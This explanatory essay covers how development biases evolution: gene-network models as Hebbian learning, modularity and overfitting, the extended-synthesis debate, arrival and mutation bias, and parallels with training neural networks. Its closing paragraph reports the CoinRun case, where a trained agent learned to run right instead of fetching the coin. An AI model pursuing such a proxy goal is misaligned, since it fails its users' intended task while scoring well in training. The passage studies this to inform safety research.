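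To find out whether internal order explains adaptability, one needs networks that do the same job, differ inside, and then learn the same new thing. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, made this comparison. Both had worked on the skull study. Their simplest task was the function $|x|$, which a network can compute with two ReLU units and one shared weight $k$:

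$$f(x) = k\,[\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x)]$$

They trained networks on positive inputs only, first towards a different slope and then back to the original one, repeated this many times, and then checked the answers for negative inputs. In the network above, changing $k$ alters both sides together, so when the right side returns to its original slope, the left side does too. A network trained from random weights usually has many units that are active on both sides. Many settings of its weights give the correct right side, and repeated training on that side can leave the network at a setting that gives the wrong left side.

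The hand-built networks forgot much less than the trained ones, and so did Picbreeder networks on a similar picture task. Lehman and Stanley also trained new networks to imitate the internal patterns of the orderly ones, and these forgot less too. This is better evidence than the skull comparison that internal order matters, because the networks began with the same outputs and got the same later training.

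The advantage depended on the new task. A hand-built network still lost its symmetry when the new slope was too far from the old one, and it can't learn an asymmetrical function without losing it. The experiments measured how well networks kept old knowledge, which is only one part of adapting. Large language models often learn a new task from a few hundred examples, and if they are as fractured inside as Kumar and colleagues suspect, a network can be easy to adapt without being neatly organised.

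## Can natural selection teach development which variants to produce?

The bacteria that Barnett and his colleagues evolved became good at switching forms because the researchers eliminated lineages that switched too slowly. Selection might also make development produce useful variants without competition between lineages. A mutation that changes how one gene regulates another can spread because it helps its carrier now, and it may also change which forms later mutations produce. Past environments would then shape development in ways that help when a new environment resembles the old ones. Biologists who have worked on this idea take much of it from machine learning theory, comparing evolving organisms to learning networks.

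### A gene network that develops into an adult

An animal's cells carry almost the same genes but differ in which ones are active. Many genes make proteins that switch other genes on or off, and these effects together form a gene regulatory network. *Plasticity-led evolution as an intrinsic property of developmental gene regulatory networks* describes a simple model of development that Andreas Wagner (not the Wagner who wrote with Altenberg) based on such networks. In the model, a list of numbers gives each gene's activity at one stage, and a matrix gives each gene's effect on every other. Together they determine the activities at the next stage.

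Watson, Wagner and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"*, used a network of this kind to study how selection changes development. An informal replication, *Reimplementation of "The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and Developmental Memory"*, gives the rule for each step:

$$P(t+1) = P(t) + \tanh\big(B\,P(t)\big) - 0.2\,P(t)$$

Here $P(t)$ is the list of gene activities, and the entry $b_{ij}$ of the matrix $B$ is the effect of gene $j$ on gene $i$. The function $\tanh$ keeps each gene's input between $-1$ and $1$, and the last term makes activity decay. Development starts from the embryo's activities, $G$, and the activities after several updates are the adult's traits.

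Both $G$ and $B$ are heritable. The environment favours a target $S$, which is a list of plus and minus signs. Fitness is $\sum_i s_iP_i$, which is highest when every adult trait is large and matches its sign in $S$. The program makes a small random change to $G$ or $B$, develops the new adult and keeps the change if fitness rises. It changes $G$ more often than $B$. A single genotype represents the whole population, assuming that each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises.

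Suppose that selection has favoured the form $(+,+,-,-)$ and that $B$ now has $b_{ij} = 1$ where two traits have the same sign in this form, $-1$ where they differ, and $0$ for a gene's effect on itself. An embryo starts at $(1,-1,-1,-1)$, so its second trait is wrong. The other three genes give the second gene an input of

$$(1)(1) + (-1)(-1) + (-1)(-1) = 3$$

Its activity after one update is $-1 + \tanh(3) + 0.2 \approx 0.2$, which already has the right sign. The other activities become about $1.6$, $-1.6$ and $-1.6$. After ten updates, all four are larger than 4 in size and have the signs of the favoured form.

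This correction fails if the embryo starts with two or three wrong traits. With two, the inputs cancel and all activity dies away. With three, the embryo develops into the mirror image, $(-,-,+,+)$, because the matrix is the same for both forms.

In machine learning, networks that restore a stored pattern from an imperfect start are called associative memories. *A neural network-based model framework for cell-fate decisions and development* applies this idea to cells, treating each stage of a cell's specialisation as a stored pattern.

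### How selection changes the connections

A small change in one connection affects fitness through the trait it acts on. Over a single update, the effect is

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial b_{ij}} = s_i\, \tanh'(h_i)\, P_j$$

where $w$ is fitness and $h_i$ is the total input to gene $i$. The slope $\tanh'$ is always positive, so a stronger connection from $j$ to $i$ helps if $s_i$ and $P_j$ have the same sign. Mutations in $G$ soon give the organism roughly the traits its environment favours, so $P_j$ usually has the sign of $s_j$. Selection then favours connections with the sign of $s_is_j$, as in the four-trait example.

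This is the rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed for nerve cells, often paraphrased as "neurons that fire together wire together". *Associative memory in gene regulation networks* describes the selected changes as "necessarily 'Hebbian'". According to the paper, their immediate benefit is that the current form develops more reliably when conditions vary.

When the target alternates, each environment adds a contribution to the matrix. In the replication's first experiment, the organism had eight traits, and the target switched between two forms every 2,000 generations for 800,000 generations. The evolved matrix resembled one calculated directly from Hebb's rule. In a second experiment, the organism had 1,764 genes, each regulated by no more than ten others, and the targets were pixel portraits of Darwin and Hebb. After evolution, an embryo that started with only a few pixels of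 a portrait developed into the whole picture.

The result depends on the nonlinear function, because with a linear rule development tends to produce an average of the past forms, even if that average has low fitness. It also depends on the choice of targets. When the replication moved Hebb's portrait sideways by two pixels, most random embryos developed into Darwin, and the few that became Hebb were noisy.

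The number of genes limits how many forms a network can store. For a Hopfield network, the standard model of associative memory, the limit is about 0.15 patterns per unit. In the replication, networks of 16 genes evolved, and 100 random embryos then developed in each. With three past targets, 96 per cent of embryos became one of the targets or its mirror image, but with four targets only 2 per cent did. Capacity did not rise steadily with the number of genes in small networks, since ten genes stored five targets almost perfectly. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

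### Goals made of shared parts

Recalling past forms is useful only if old environments return. To prepare a lineage for a new environment, development would have to produce forms that selection has never favoured. This could work if new environments share parts with old ones.

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported that changing goals of this kind can make networks modular. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, simulated networks that evolved towards one constant goal usually had no modules. Even networks that started out modular soon gained connections that raised their fitness and made them less modular. When the goal kept changing but each new goal combined the same subgoals differently, the networks evolved a module for each subgoal and could meet the next goal with a few changes to the connections between modules. *An Analytically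 Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) uses a mathematical model to explain why such goals can also speed up evolution.

Merav Parter, Kashtan and Alon tested adaptation to unfamiliar goals in *Facilitated Variation*, which takes its name from Kirschner and Gerhart's theory. They evolved circuits of simple logic gates and, separately, RNA molecules. One goal for the circuits was

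$$(x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ OR } (w \text{ XOR } z)$$

Every 20 generations, the goal could change to a related one in which "equals" replaced one of the XORs. Each change reverses the correct output for half of the 16 possible inputs, yet after a few thousand generations the circuits could usually adapt with one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved under a constant goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations to adapt.

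The researchers then mixed equal numbers from the two kinds of population and set a goal that combined familiar subgoals in a new way. Descendants of the population with changing goals took over in about 75 per cent of runs with circuits and 68 per cent with RNA, compared with the 50 per cent expected if there were no difference. When one subgoal was entirely new, they still took over in about 70 per cent of circuit runs, but had no significant advantage with RNA. When the goal was chosen at random, they had no advantage with circuits either.

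Under a constant goal, with even slight selection for smaller circuits, the circuits' ability to adapt easily also declined within a few tens of generations. Circuits that adapt easily usually contain more gates than a single goal requires, so they are not the fittest when the goal is constant.

### Overfitting to past environments

A learning system overfits when it gets better on its training examples but worse on new ones. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) proposed that development can overfit to past environments in the same way, and that known remedies for overfitting should have biological counterparts.

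Their simulated organism had 16 traits, arranged as four body parts with four traits each. Each part had two useful states, such as wings present and wings absent, which were exact opposites. The environments favoured different combinations of these states. Kouvaris and colleagues counted eight combinations in total, ignoring their mirror images. The organism evolved in only three of these environments, which alternated. To find out what development had become likely to produce, the researchers kept $B$ fixed, developed 5,000 random embryos and recorded the adults.

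| Conditions during evolution | Adults from random embryos |
|---|---|
| Environment changes every 2 generations | One compromise form that no environment had favoured |
| Every 40,000 generations | The three past targets, and less often three new combinations |
| Every 2 million generations | The first two targets |
| Every 4 million generations | Only the first target |
| Every 20,000 generations, with noisy targets | Mostly the past targets, but new combinations more often than without noise |
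| Every 20,000 generations, with a cost that penalises strong connections most | Much the same as with noise |
| Every 20,000 generations, with an equal pressure against every connection | All eight combinations |

Kouvaris and colleagues found no rate of environmental change that by itself led development to produce all eight combinations. When the environment changed every 20,000 generations, with no noise and no penalty on strong connections, development became better at producing the full set and then worse, although it kept improving at producing the three past targets. Noise only delayed this decline. The penalty stopped it, but development still could not produce at least one combination.

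A calculation with Hebb's rule suggests why the equal pressure worked better. A part's two useful states are opposites, so two traits in the same part always keep the same relationship, and three environments contribute $3$ or $-3$ to the connection between them. Two traits in different parts should have no connection, because their contributions cancel across all eight combinations. But three contributions of $1$ or $-1$ cannot add up to zero, so a sample of three environments always creates a false connection between these traits, usually of size 1. Subtracting 1.5 from the size of every connection, down to a minimum of zero, leaves the true ones at 1.5 and removes the false ones of size 1. Halving every connection also leaves the true ones at 1.5, but only reduces those false ones to 0.5.

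This remedy works when the body parts really are independent. If two parts had happened to vary together in all three environments, the false connection between them would have been as strong as a true one, and a penalty on connections could not have separated the false from the true. The penalty also has to be the right size, because at a little less than twice the most effective level, the network learned nothing about its past environments.

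Kouvaris and colleagues also tested whether these biases speed up adaptation. They kept $B$ fixed again and let only the embryo evolve, for up to 2,500 generations in each of the eight environments. The organisms that had evolved under an equal pressure against every connection adapted fastest. There was one target that the other organisms never reached.

Pressure for simplicity helped here, whereas it made Parter's circuits less adaptable under a constant goal. This experiment penalised connections and Parter's penalised gates, but the environments also differed. With several related goals, connections that help with only one are weaker than those that help with all, so a penalty tends to remove the less general ones. A constant goal creates no such difference in strength to guide which connections are removed.

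### Where the equivalence ends

Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, argue that learning and evolution are mathematically equivalent in this respect. A procedure that changes a connection at random and keeps improvements moves in the same direction as one that calculates the best change from the error, "at least in the limit where changes affect one connection at a time". The derivative of fitness given earlier implies the same mathematical equivalence when changes are small enough.

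The match with Hebb's rule also requires that the organism already have roughly the form its environment favours, because Hebbian learning strengthens combinations that occur often, whereas selection strengthens useful ones. This is why $G$ must evolve faster than $B$.

The other parallels are predictions that simulations supported in one small system. Kouvaris and colleagues compare a slowly changing environment to a high learning rate, random variation in the target to noisy training data, and the cost of making regulatory proteins to a penalty on large weights. The successful predictions make the comparison useful, but they don't establish that real environments or real costs have these effects.

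Calling this "learning" is partly a choice of word. Nothing in the model selects for future success, and the new forms are useful only because the experimenters built future environments from the same parts as the past ones. Machine learning relies on the same assumption when it tests a network on examples that resemble its training data.

Selection is also unusually effective in these models because the program keeps every improvement, however small. In a real population of 1,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.001 per cent has almost the same chance of spreading as one with no effect. If most changes to regulatory connections have effects that weak, drift in real populations could erase changes like those that accumulate in the models.

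Environments may also need to last a long time for selection to have this effect. In the experiments on noise and costs, which ran for nine million generations, each environment lasted 20,000 generations at a time and returned 150 times. For a fruit fly with ten generations a year, 20,000 generations is 2,000 years. But Parter and her colleagues got their results with a change every 20 generations, and many other rates worked, so the required interval depends heavily on the model.

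Some developmental bias can arise without past selection. Munteanu and Solé (2008), in *Neutrality and Robustness in Evo-Devo*, examined every possible network of four genes in a row of eight cells, where each of 12 links could activate, inhibit or be absent. Of the $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible networks, 405,908 settled into a steady state, and these produced only 457 different patterns across the cells. Some patterns came from many networks and others from few. Biologists who found such a bias in an animal therefore could not assume that past environments had produced it.

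Modules can also evolve without changing goals. In the simulations of *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, they evolved when one genotype had to keep an old pattern of gene activity and add a new one, as different organs of the same body require. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* found that this effect was greater in networks with fewer connections. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, which simulated hosts and parasites with alternating targets, modularity did not increase under any settings the researchers tried.

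Even when selection aligns variation with the environment, adaptation may not become much faster. Draghi and Whitlock (2012) simulated gene networks that could respond to their surroundings. When the best values of two traits rose and fell together, mutations came to change both traits together. This supports the idea that past selection shaped the mutational variation in fly wings. But these populations did not respond to selection much faster than populations that evolved in a constant environment. Their genetic correlations also changed easily, which makes it harder to explain how the pattern in fly wings could have stayed the same for tens of millions of years.

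### Evidence from living organisms

Evidence outside simulations is thin. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* also compared real bacteria and concluded that species from more variable habitats have more modular networks of chemical reactions. A later paper, *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, questioned this. Even if the correlation holds, it is weak evidence that changing goals caused the modules. Bacteria in variable habitats also need one genotype to do several jobs, which *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes as a possible cause of modularity.

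Stansfield and Parsons give an example that looks more like memory. In the laboratory, researchers induced several species of *Pheidole* ants to produce supersoldiers, a caste of very large soldiers. Stansfield and Parsons report that this ability seems to have lasted for 45 to 60 million years without use. The ants are good evidence that development can recall past forms, although genes that the colony still needs for other castes may have preserved much of the machinery. The example doesn't show whether development can produce useful forms that selection has never favoured.

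The ants also differ from some models of memory in how they recover the old form. According to *On the evolutionary origin of discrete phenotypic plasticity*, an earlier model could switch between stored adult forms only through a mutation. The paper therefore adds a sensor gene that responds to the environment, so a single genotype can produce more than one form.

We can't tell from Barnett's bacteria whether evolution generalises, because they only ever needed two familiar forms. To test this, researchers could evolve some microbes under several combinations of food and temperature and others under constant conditions, then compare how quickly each group adapts to new combinations of the same foods and temperatures. If the models are right, the microbes from varied conditions should adapt faster to the new combinations, but not to conditions unrelated to those they evolved in.

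## Is developmental bias a cause of evolution?

If past selection can shape development, as the models of evolving gene networks suggest, and development then affects which variants selection can act on, it seems natural to count development as a cause of evolution. Many evolutionary biologists have refused to do so. They accept that embryos produce some forms more readily than others, but disagree with their critics about how much this matters and what counts as a cause.

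### Mayr's two kinds of cause

In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), Ernst Mayr, one of the founders of the Modern Synthesis, asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started flying south on the night of 25 August. One answer is that the shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate and a cold front had arrived that night. Mayr called these proximate causes, which operate within an animal's lifetime. Another answer is that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so selection had favoured birds that left. Mayr called this an ultimate cause, which lies in the history of the species.

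Mayr's distinction put development on the proximate side. An embryologist could explain how a centipede grows 47 pairs of legs, but only an evolutionary biologist could explain why its species came to have them. In 1983 Maynard Smith, who led the 1985 paper that defined developmental constraints, similarly wrote that evolution happens in populations, not in individuals. A population evolves when some variants become more common and others rarer. Selection and drift change those frequencies, but a growing embryo does not. In 1994 Mayr called the developmental biologists' arguments "hopelessly mixed up" because they treated a proximate cause as an evolutionary one.

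The distinction prevents confusion, since knowing how a warbler senses day length doesn't explain why warblers migrate. But the same fact can belong on both sides of the distinction. If every centipede embryo adds its segments in pairs, that fact concerns both how individuals grow and which variants the population will contain.

### The extended evolutionary synthesis

Kevin Laland, an evolutionary biologist at the University of St Andrews, and several colleagues attacked Mayr's distinction in 2011. Their reply to critics, *More on how and why* (2013), emphasised reciprocal causation, in which development and selection affect each other. They admitted that the various groups calling for change looked more like "a disorganized protest movement" than an alternative government, and that nobody had yet stated clearly what an extended evolutionary synthesis would contain.

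A year later *Nature* published a debate, *Does evolutionary theory need a rethink?* (2014), in which Laland and colleagues argued for change and Gregory Wray, Hopi Hoekstra and colleagues argued against it. Laland and colleagues said that standard theory neglects four processes: developmental bias, the direct effect of the environment on traits, the ways organisms alter their own environments, and inheritance by means other than genes. They argued that all four are causes of evolution as well as outcomes, and that standard theory treats them only as outcomes.

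Laland and colleagues' main example of developmental bias was the cichlid fishes of Lake Malawi and Lake Tanganyika. Malawi cichlids are more closely related to each other than to those in Tanganyika, yet both lakes have species with fleshy lips, species with protruding foreheads and species with short, strong jaws. Laland and colleagues thought it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection on random variation had produced the same set of forms twice. They found it more plausible that cichlid development makes these forms easy to produce and that selection then favours them in both lakes.

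The coincidence is extraordinary only if cichlids lack variation in other directions. If fish in both lakes varied widely in every direction, similar food would be enough to produce similar jaws. The argument therefore depends on which variants cichlid embryos produce before selection acts on them, and we can't determine that from the lakes alone.

Uller, Moczek and colleagues made the case more carefully in *Developmental bias and evolution* (2018). They called the choice between bias and selection a false dichotomy, because selection can change the bias and the two together determine what evolves. In a post of the same title for general readers, Uller adds that natural selection still determines which variants remain. Its effect depends on the variants available, and development produces all of them.

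This is a strong position, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret. Uller cites the fly-wing measurements by Houle and colleagues as support for the idea that evolution goes where development allows. But past selection could also explain why mutation and divergence match, as Rohner and Berger point out. Reciprocal causation is compatible with either explanation, so a match alone can't test it. A test would have to show that a bias existed first and then changed the course of evolution.

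Advocates also differ about how much evolutionary theory should change. According to the Royal Society's *Redefining evolutionary biology* (2015), a post about a paper by Laland and others, the extended synthesis has its own assumptions and predictions but does not replace traditional thinking. Müller's *Why an extended evolutionary synthesis is necessary* (2017) presents a framework that differs from the Modern Synthesis in its core logic.

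### What the critics accept and reject

Wray and colleagues replied that they already studied all four processes and saw no need for a new name. Darwin, for example, had written a book about earthworms that alter the soil they live in. Evolution can happen without the four processes, so Wray and colleagues described them as "add-ons" to selection, drift, mutation, recombination and gene flow. They also thought there was too little evidence to judge how much developmental bias affects adaptation. They argued that what matters in the end is which differences between individuals are heritable and useful, not the mechanism that produced them.

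Lande's equation supports this last argument. If two populations have the same G matrix and experience the same selection, the equation predicts the same response in both, even if their embryos develop differently. So a breeder who knows G doesn't need embryology to predict the next generation's response. But G doesn't show which new variants will arise later, and these differed between the two bacterial circuits that made the same stripe.

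Charlesworth, Barton and Charlesworth (2017), in *The sources of adaptive variation*, addressed the claim that variation is not random. They explained that in the Modern Synthesis, a mutation is random in the sense that it arises regardless of whether it will help. The founders of the Modern Synthesis recognised that development limits what mutations can do, and they never supposed that every change in form was equally likely. A challenge to the Modern Synthesis would be evidence that useful variants tend to appear because they are useful, so that a whole population could adapt without selection. Charlesworth and her colleagues reviewed the claims for such processes, including directed mutation and the inheritance of acquired traits, and found no support for an important role in adaptation.

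This is a convincing defence of random mutation in their sense, but it doesn't answer Uller, who doesn't claim that mutations arise because they will be useful. Charlesworth and colleagues set developmental constraints aside because biologists had already studied them within the Modern Synthesis. That shows the existing theory can include these constraints, but not how often development affects the outcome.

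Erik Svensson, an evolutionary ecologist at Lund University, made a similar argument about reciprocal causation in *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* (2018). Biologists had long modelled such feedback, for instance when predators and prey evolve in response to each other, or when a variant's success depends on how common it is. Svensson agreed that this feedback matters and thought biologists could study it further, but he denied that it required a new synthesis. He argued that quantitative genetics, the field that uses the G matrix, is more flexible than its critics suppose.

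### Facts, history and the word "cause"

Lewens (2019), in *The Extended Evolutionary Synthesis*, separates the factual disputes from disputes about history and concepts, and people can take different sides on each. In his account, Brakefield's work on eyespots is among the best evidence for developmental bias, but Brakefield had not endorsed calls to rebuild evolutionary theory. People who think of mainstream evolutionary theory as a list of assumptions from the 1940s will probably want to revise it, while those who think of it as a growing set of tools will see the eyespot experiments as proof that it already works.

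| Question | Kind of dispute | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Does development make some variants more common? | Fact | Both sides say yes |
| Do such differences change what evolves? | Fact | Good evidence for biased mutation in molecules, unclear for body form |
| Did the Modern Synthesis neglect development? | History | Disputed |
| Is bias a cause of evolution, or a condition under which selection works? | Meaning of "cause" | Disputed, and more data alone can't settle it |

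Some critics reserve "evolutionary process" for whatever changes gene frequencies directly. Lewens doubts that this works even for selection. If a mutation spreads because its carriers mature sooner, the direct causes are events such as individual animals mating earlier and giving birth more often. "Selection" is a name for the resulting differences in expected reproduction. He suggests asking instead whether it is useful to group certain events and model them together. Biologists treat runaway sexual selection as a separate process, although it is also a kind of natural selection, because its models explain traits that would otherwise be puzzling.

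Lewens also discusses an argument that drift is a cause because changing the size of a population changes how strongly it drifts. An experimenter could apply the same test to development by altering how an organism develops, keeping selection the same, and seeing whether the population evolves differently. If it did, development would be a cause in the ordinary sense, whatever Mayr's categories imply.

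In the earlier *Beyond constraints and spandrels*, Arthur thought that the extreme versions of neo-Darwinism and evo-devo contradict each other but that the moderate versions agree, since both allow developmental bias and selection to determine evolution's direction together. The remaining task was to measure the bias and the fitness landscape in natural populations.

The dispute has nevertheless continued. *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age* (2025) studies the extended synthesis as a movement and describes it as a challenge to the tenet that random mutation and selection alone drive evolution. Charlesworth and colleagues would reject that description, because the Modern Synthesis always included drift. *Evolving a Field* (2026), on the study of human evolution, concludes that work on developmental bias has added to established theory without replacing any of it.

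### Yampolsky and Stoltzfus's argument

In 1993 Hudson Reeve and Paul Sherman objected that appeals to developmental constraints merely repeated that development shapes variation, and that nobody had explained how a bias in development could overcome selection. Their objection relied on an older argument by the population geneticists Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, who had treated mutation as a pressure opposing selection. Suppose that a mutation arises in one individual in a million each generation and lowers fitness by 1 per cent. Selection then limits the mutation to about one individual in 10,000 ($10^{-6}/0.01$), so mutation is far too weak to overcome selection.

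Lev Yampolsky and Arlin Stoltzfus answered this in *Bias in the introduction of variation as an orienting factor in evolution* (2001). Fisher and Haldane had considered variants that a population already has. But selection can't favour a variant until it arises, so a bias in which variants arise first can affect evolution without overpowering selection. Yampolsky and Stoltzfus simulated a population that could adapt in either of two ways, one more useful and the other more likely to arise. Their theory describes arrival bias, the effect that appeared in the simulations of biomorphs.

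Suppose that a common mutation gives a 1 per cent advantage and arises ten times as often as a better mutation that gives 2 per cent. Suppose too that the two don't work together, so whichever takes over first shuts out the other. In a population of $N$ individuals, a mutation with rate $\mu$ arises $N\mu$ times per generation. Most new mutations disappear by chance while they are still rare, even if they are useful. One with a small advantage $s$ survives with a probability of about $2s$, so successful copies appear at a rate of about

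$$N\mu \times 2s$$

| In a population of 1,000 | Common mutation | Better mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per individual | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| A new copy appears every | 1,000 generations | 10,000 generations |
| Chance that a copy survives | 2% | 4% |
| A successful copy appears every | 50,000 generations | 250,000 generations |

A successful mutation needs only a little over 1,000 generations to take over, so it has usually finished before a successful copy of the other appears. The common mutation therefore wins about five times as often:

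$$\frac{\mu_1 s_1}{\mu_2 s_2} = \frac{10 \times 0.01}{1 \times 0.02} = 5$$

Now suppose that a very large population already contains both mutations, and the common one starts out ten times as frequent. The better mutation gains on it by a factor of $1.02/1.01$ each generation. The two are equally common after about 234 generations, and after 1,000 the better one outnumbers the other by about 1,900 to one. It wins almost every time, as Fisher and Haldane's reasoning implies.

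The number of new mutations per generation determines which result applies. In a population of 10 million with the same mutation rates, a successful copy of the common mutation appears about every 5 generations, and of the better mutation about every 25. The common mutation's 20-generation lead matters little when the better mutation needs hundreds of generations to take over. *Constructive neutral evolution* points out that bias can influence evolution when new variants arrive rarely, not when mutation is especially frequent.

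The theory also applies where every mutation is equally likely but several of them lead to the same result. In DNA, the three letters ATG code for the protein building block methionine. Of the nine possible single-letter changes, three produce isoleucine, two produce leucine and one produces valine. If all nine are equally likely, isoleucine arises three times as often as valine. A developmental system that turns many mutations into the same kind of limb would have a similar effect.

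*Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) accepts that Salazar-Ciudad has a point in objecting to the word "bias", but keeps the word and gives it a clear baseline. In the paper, bias means that a uniform distribution of mutations produces an uneven distribution of phenotypes. This definition doesn't assume that all imaginable forms should be equally common.

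### Mutation bias in molecules

Researchers can test the theory by changing which mutations are likely and leaving selection alone. James Horton and colleagues did this in 2021 with two strains of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that had lost the ability to swim and were under selection to recover it. One strain recovered through the same single-letter DNA change more than 95 per cent of the time, while the other recovered through various changes in several genes. The first strain had a mutational hotspot, a place in the DNA where errors are especially frequent. When the team removed the hotspot by altering DNA letters without changing the protein, that strain began to adapt in various ways. When they built the hotspot into the other strain, it recovered through the single change 80 per cent of the time.

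Smaller biases also matter. Each DNA letter can be replaced by any of the other three. One of these changes is a transition (between A and G, or between C and T), and the other two are transversions. If all mutations were equally likely, there would be half as many transitions as transversions. Transitions are more frequent in the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and Joshua Payne and colleagues (2019) counted 1,755 transitions and 1,020 transversions among its resistance mutations in one database, 3.4 times the expected ratio. In some resistant bacteria, isoleucine had replaced methionine, a change that one transition or either of two transversions can make. Transitions accounted for 88 of these replacements and transversions for 49, or 3.6 times the expected ratio. The resulting protein is the same in every case, so selection for a better protein can't explain the difference.

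In 2022 Alejandro Cano, Stoltzfus and others estimated how strongly mutation rates influence which adaptations occur, on a scale from 0 (no influence) to 1 (a mutation that arises twice as often contributes to adaptation twice as often). They analysed resistance in tuberculosis and laboratory adaptation in *E. coli* and yeast, and found a roughly proportional influence in all three. Evidence from larger organisms is sparser. Jay Storz and colleagues (2019) compared 35 pairs of bird species from high and low altitudes. Of 22 changes that helped haemoglobin bind oxygen in the high-altitude birds, 10 were at a type of DNA site that mutates unusually often, compared with about two expected by chance.

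Svensson and David Berger, the co-author of the *Sepsis* studies, were more sceptical. In *The role of mutation bias in adaptive evolution* (2019), they found little support for mutation bias as an independent force. They wrote that it could affect adaptation in small populations with limited variation, as standard theory already implies, so they do not dispute Stoltzfus's mathematics. The microbial data suggest that a limited supply of mutations is fairly common, but whether an effect that depends on selection counts as "independent" is again a question of definition.

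Stoltzfus does not support the reformers either, and in *Why we don't want another "Synthesis"* (2017) rejects the idea that evolutionary biology needs any such grand theory. In a published review of the article, the biochemist W. Ford Doolittle highlights its claim that the original Modern Synthesis assumed populations already had enough variation to adapt to most changes. If so, the founders of the Modern Synthesis had reason to think that the order in which mutations arise would seldom matter.

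### Does the result extend to body form?

The molecular studies concern errors in copying or repairing DNA, which the 1985 definition of developmental constraint excludes. Arrival bias is supposed to work the same way when the unevenness comes from development, but nobody has tested this for animal shapes as thoroughly as for resistance mutations.

Arrival bias probably has a weaker effect on body form. The size of a limb or the shape of a wing usually depends on many genes, and most populations already contain variants of them. Breeders can change such traits within tens of generations without waiting for new mutations, and in this situation the better variant wins. Arrival bias should matter more for changes that need a rare mutation of large effect. Kathleen Xie and colleagues reported a probable example in 2019. Freshwater sticklebacks have repeatedly lost their pelvic fins through deletions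 in the same stretch of DNA, which normally switches on a gene in the developing pelvis. This stretch breaks and loses material unusually often. Arrival bias can therefore affect body form, although here too the bias is in how DNA mutates, not in how the embryo develops.

The best evidence for bias that does come from development is predictive. Hordijk reports that Brakefield and Kathryn Kavanagh both used laboratory animals to predict which combinations of traits related species would have. Kavanagh predicted the relative lengths of the bones in fingers and toes. The predictions are impressive, but they don't rule out the possibility that selection favoured the same combinations in both the laboratory animals' ancestors and their relatives. Stansfield and Parsons describe a study in which evolution was three to four times slower when selection pointed away from the direction of greatest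 heritable variation, but this is an effect on the speed of evolution and not necessarily on its outcome.

An experimenter could adapt Horton's experiment to development by evolving many populations with each of the two bacterial stripe circuits, under conditions that reward a flat glow as much as one that increases with the sugar. If development can direct evolution, populations with the "opposing gradients" circuit should evolve a flat glow far more often than those with the other circuit, even though selection is the same for both.

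### Explaining what training leaves in a network

Researchers who study trained networks have a similar argument about usefulness and history. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts of a network do. In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, criticised much of this work for examining only the finished network. She compared the problem to one in biology involving the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Europeans once thought that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was a generous host, and only the history of the two species shows that it is a victim. Similarly, a researcher may find a tidy pattern in a network and invent a plausible purpose for it, when the pattern might be a by-product, like Gould's spandrels, or a leftover from early training. Saphra proposed studying how such patterns arise during training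 as well as what they do at the end.

Many image networks have units that respond mainly to one class of image, such as dogs, but a trained network may not need these units to recognise that class. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos reported in 2020 that discouraging this selectivity during training did little harm and sometimes raised accuracy. In 2023 Omkar Ranadive and colleagues found that the units appeared in the first few epochs and then mostly receded. Suppressing them early damaged training, while suppressing them later had little effect on accuracy. The units' current function therefore explains little about why they exist, but their usefulness earlier in training is part of the explanation.

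Saphra, Angelica Chen and others applied the approach to language in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They studied models that learn to fill in missing words. In these models, some attention heads (the components that move information between words) come to follow grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. This pattern appeared abruptly as the loss fell steeply, and the models' grasp of grammar improved soon afterwards. Suppressing the pattern throughout training kept the models from acquiring normal grammatical abilities, while suppressing it only briefly produced a better final model than normal training did. The pattern was useful, but it also competed with other useful things the model could have learned.

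Because these experiments change the course of training, they meet the standard for a cause that the cichlid comparison does not. They also show something like arrival bias. With cross-entropy loss, the push to improve an answer is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Suppose a network quickly learns an easy clue that raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99 on most examples. The push to learn a slower but more reliable clue from those examples then falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect "gradient starvation". Unlike the two competing mutations, both clues can exist in the same network, and any examples the easy clue gets wrong still push the network towards the reliable one.

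Whether training history is a proximate or an ultimate cause, in Mayr's terms, depends on the analogy. If weights correspond to genes, training is the network's evolution, and its history gives the ultimate explanation. If training corresponds to development, its history gives a proximate explanation, and the ultimate explanation is why engineers kept that design. Saphra's argument works under either analogy, because it requires only that the finished network is a poor guide to how it came about.

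A critic could answer her much as Wray and his colleagues answered Laland. Two networks with identical weights behave identically, so someone who fully understood a network's weights could predict its behavior without knowing its history. But nobody understands the weights of a large network that well, and Lehman and Stanley found that networks with the same outputs can respond differently to further training.

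## Why does it matter for AI safety which solutions training reaches?

Two networks with the same training score can behave differently in use. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so the reward couldn't determine which one the agent learned. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training levels largely solved the problem.

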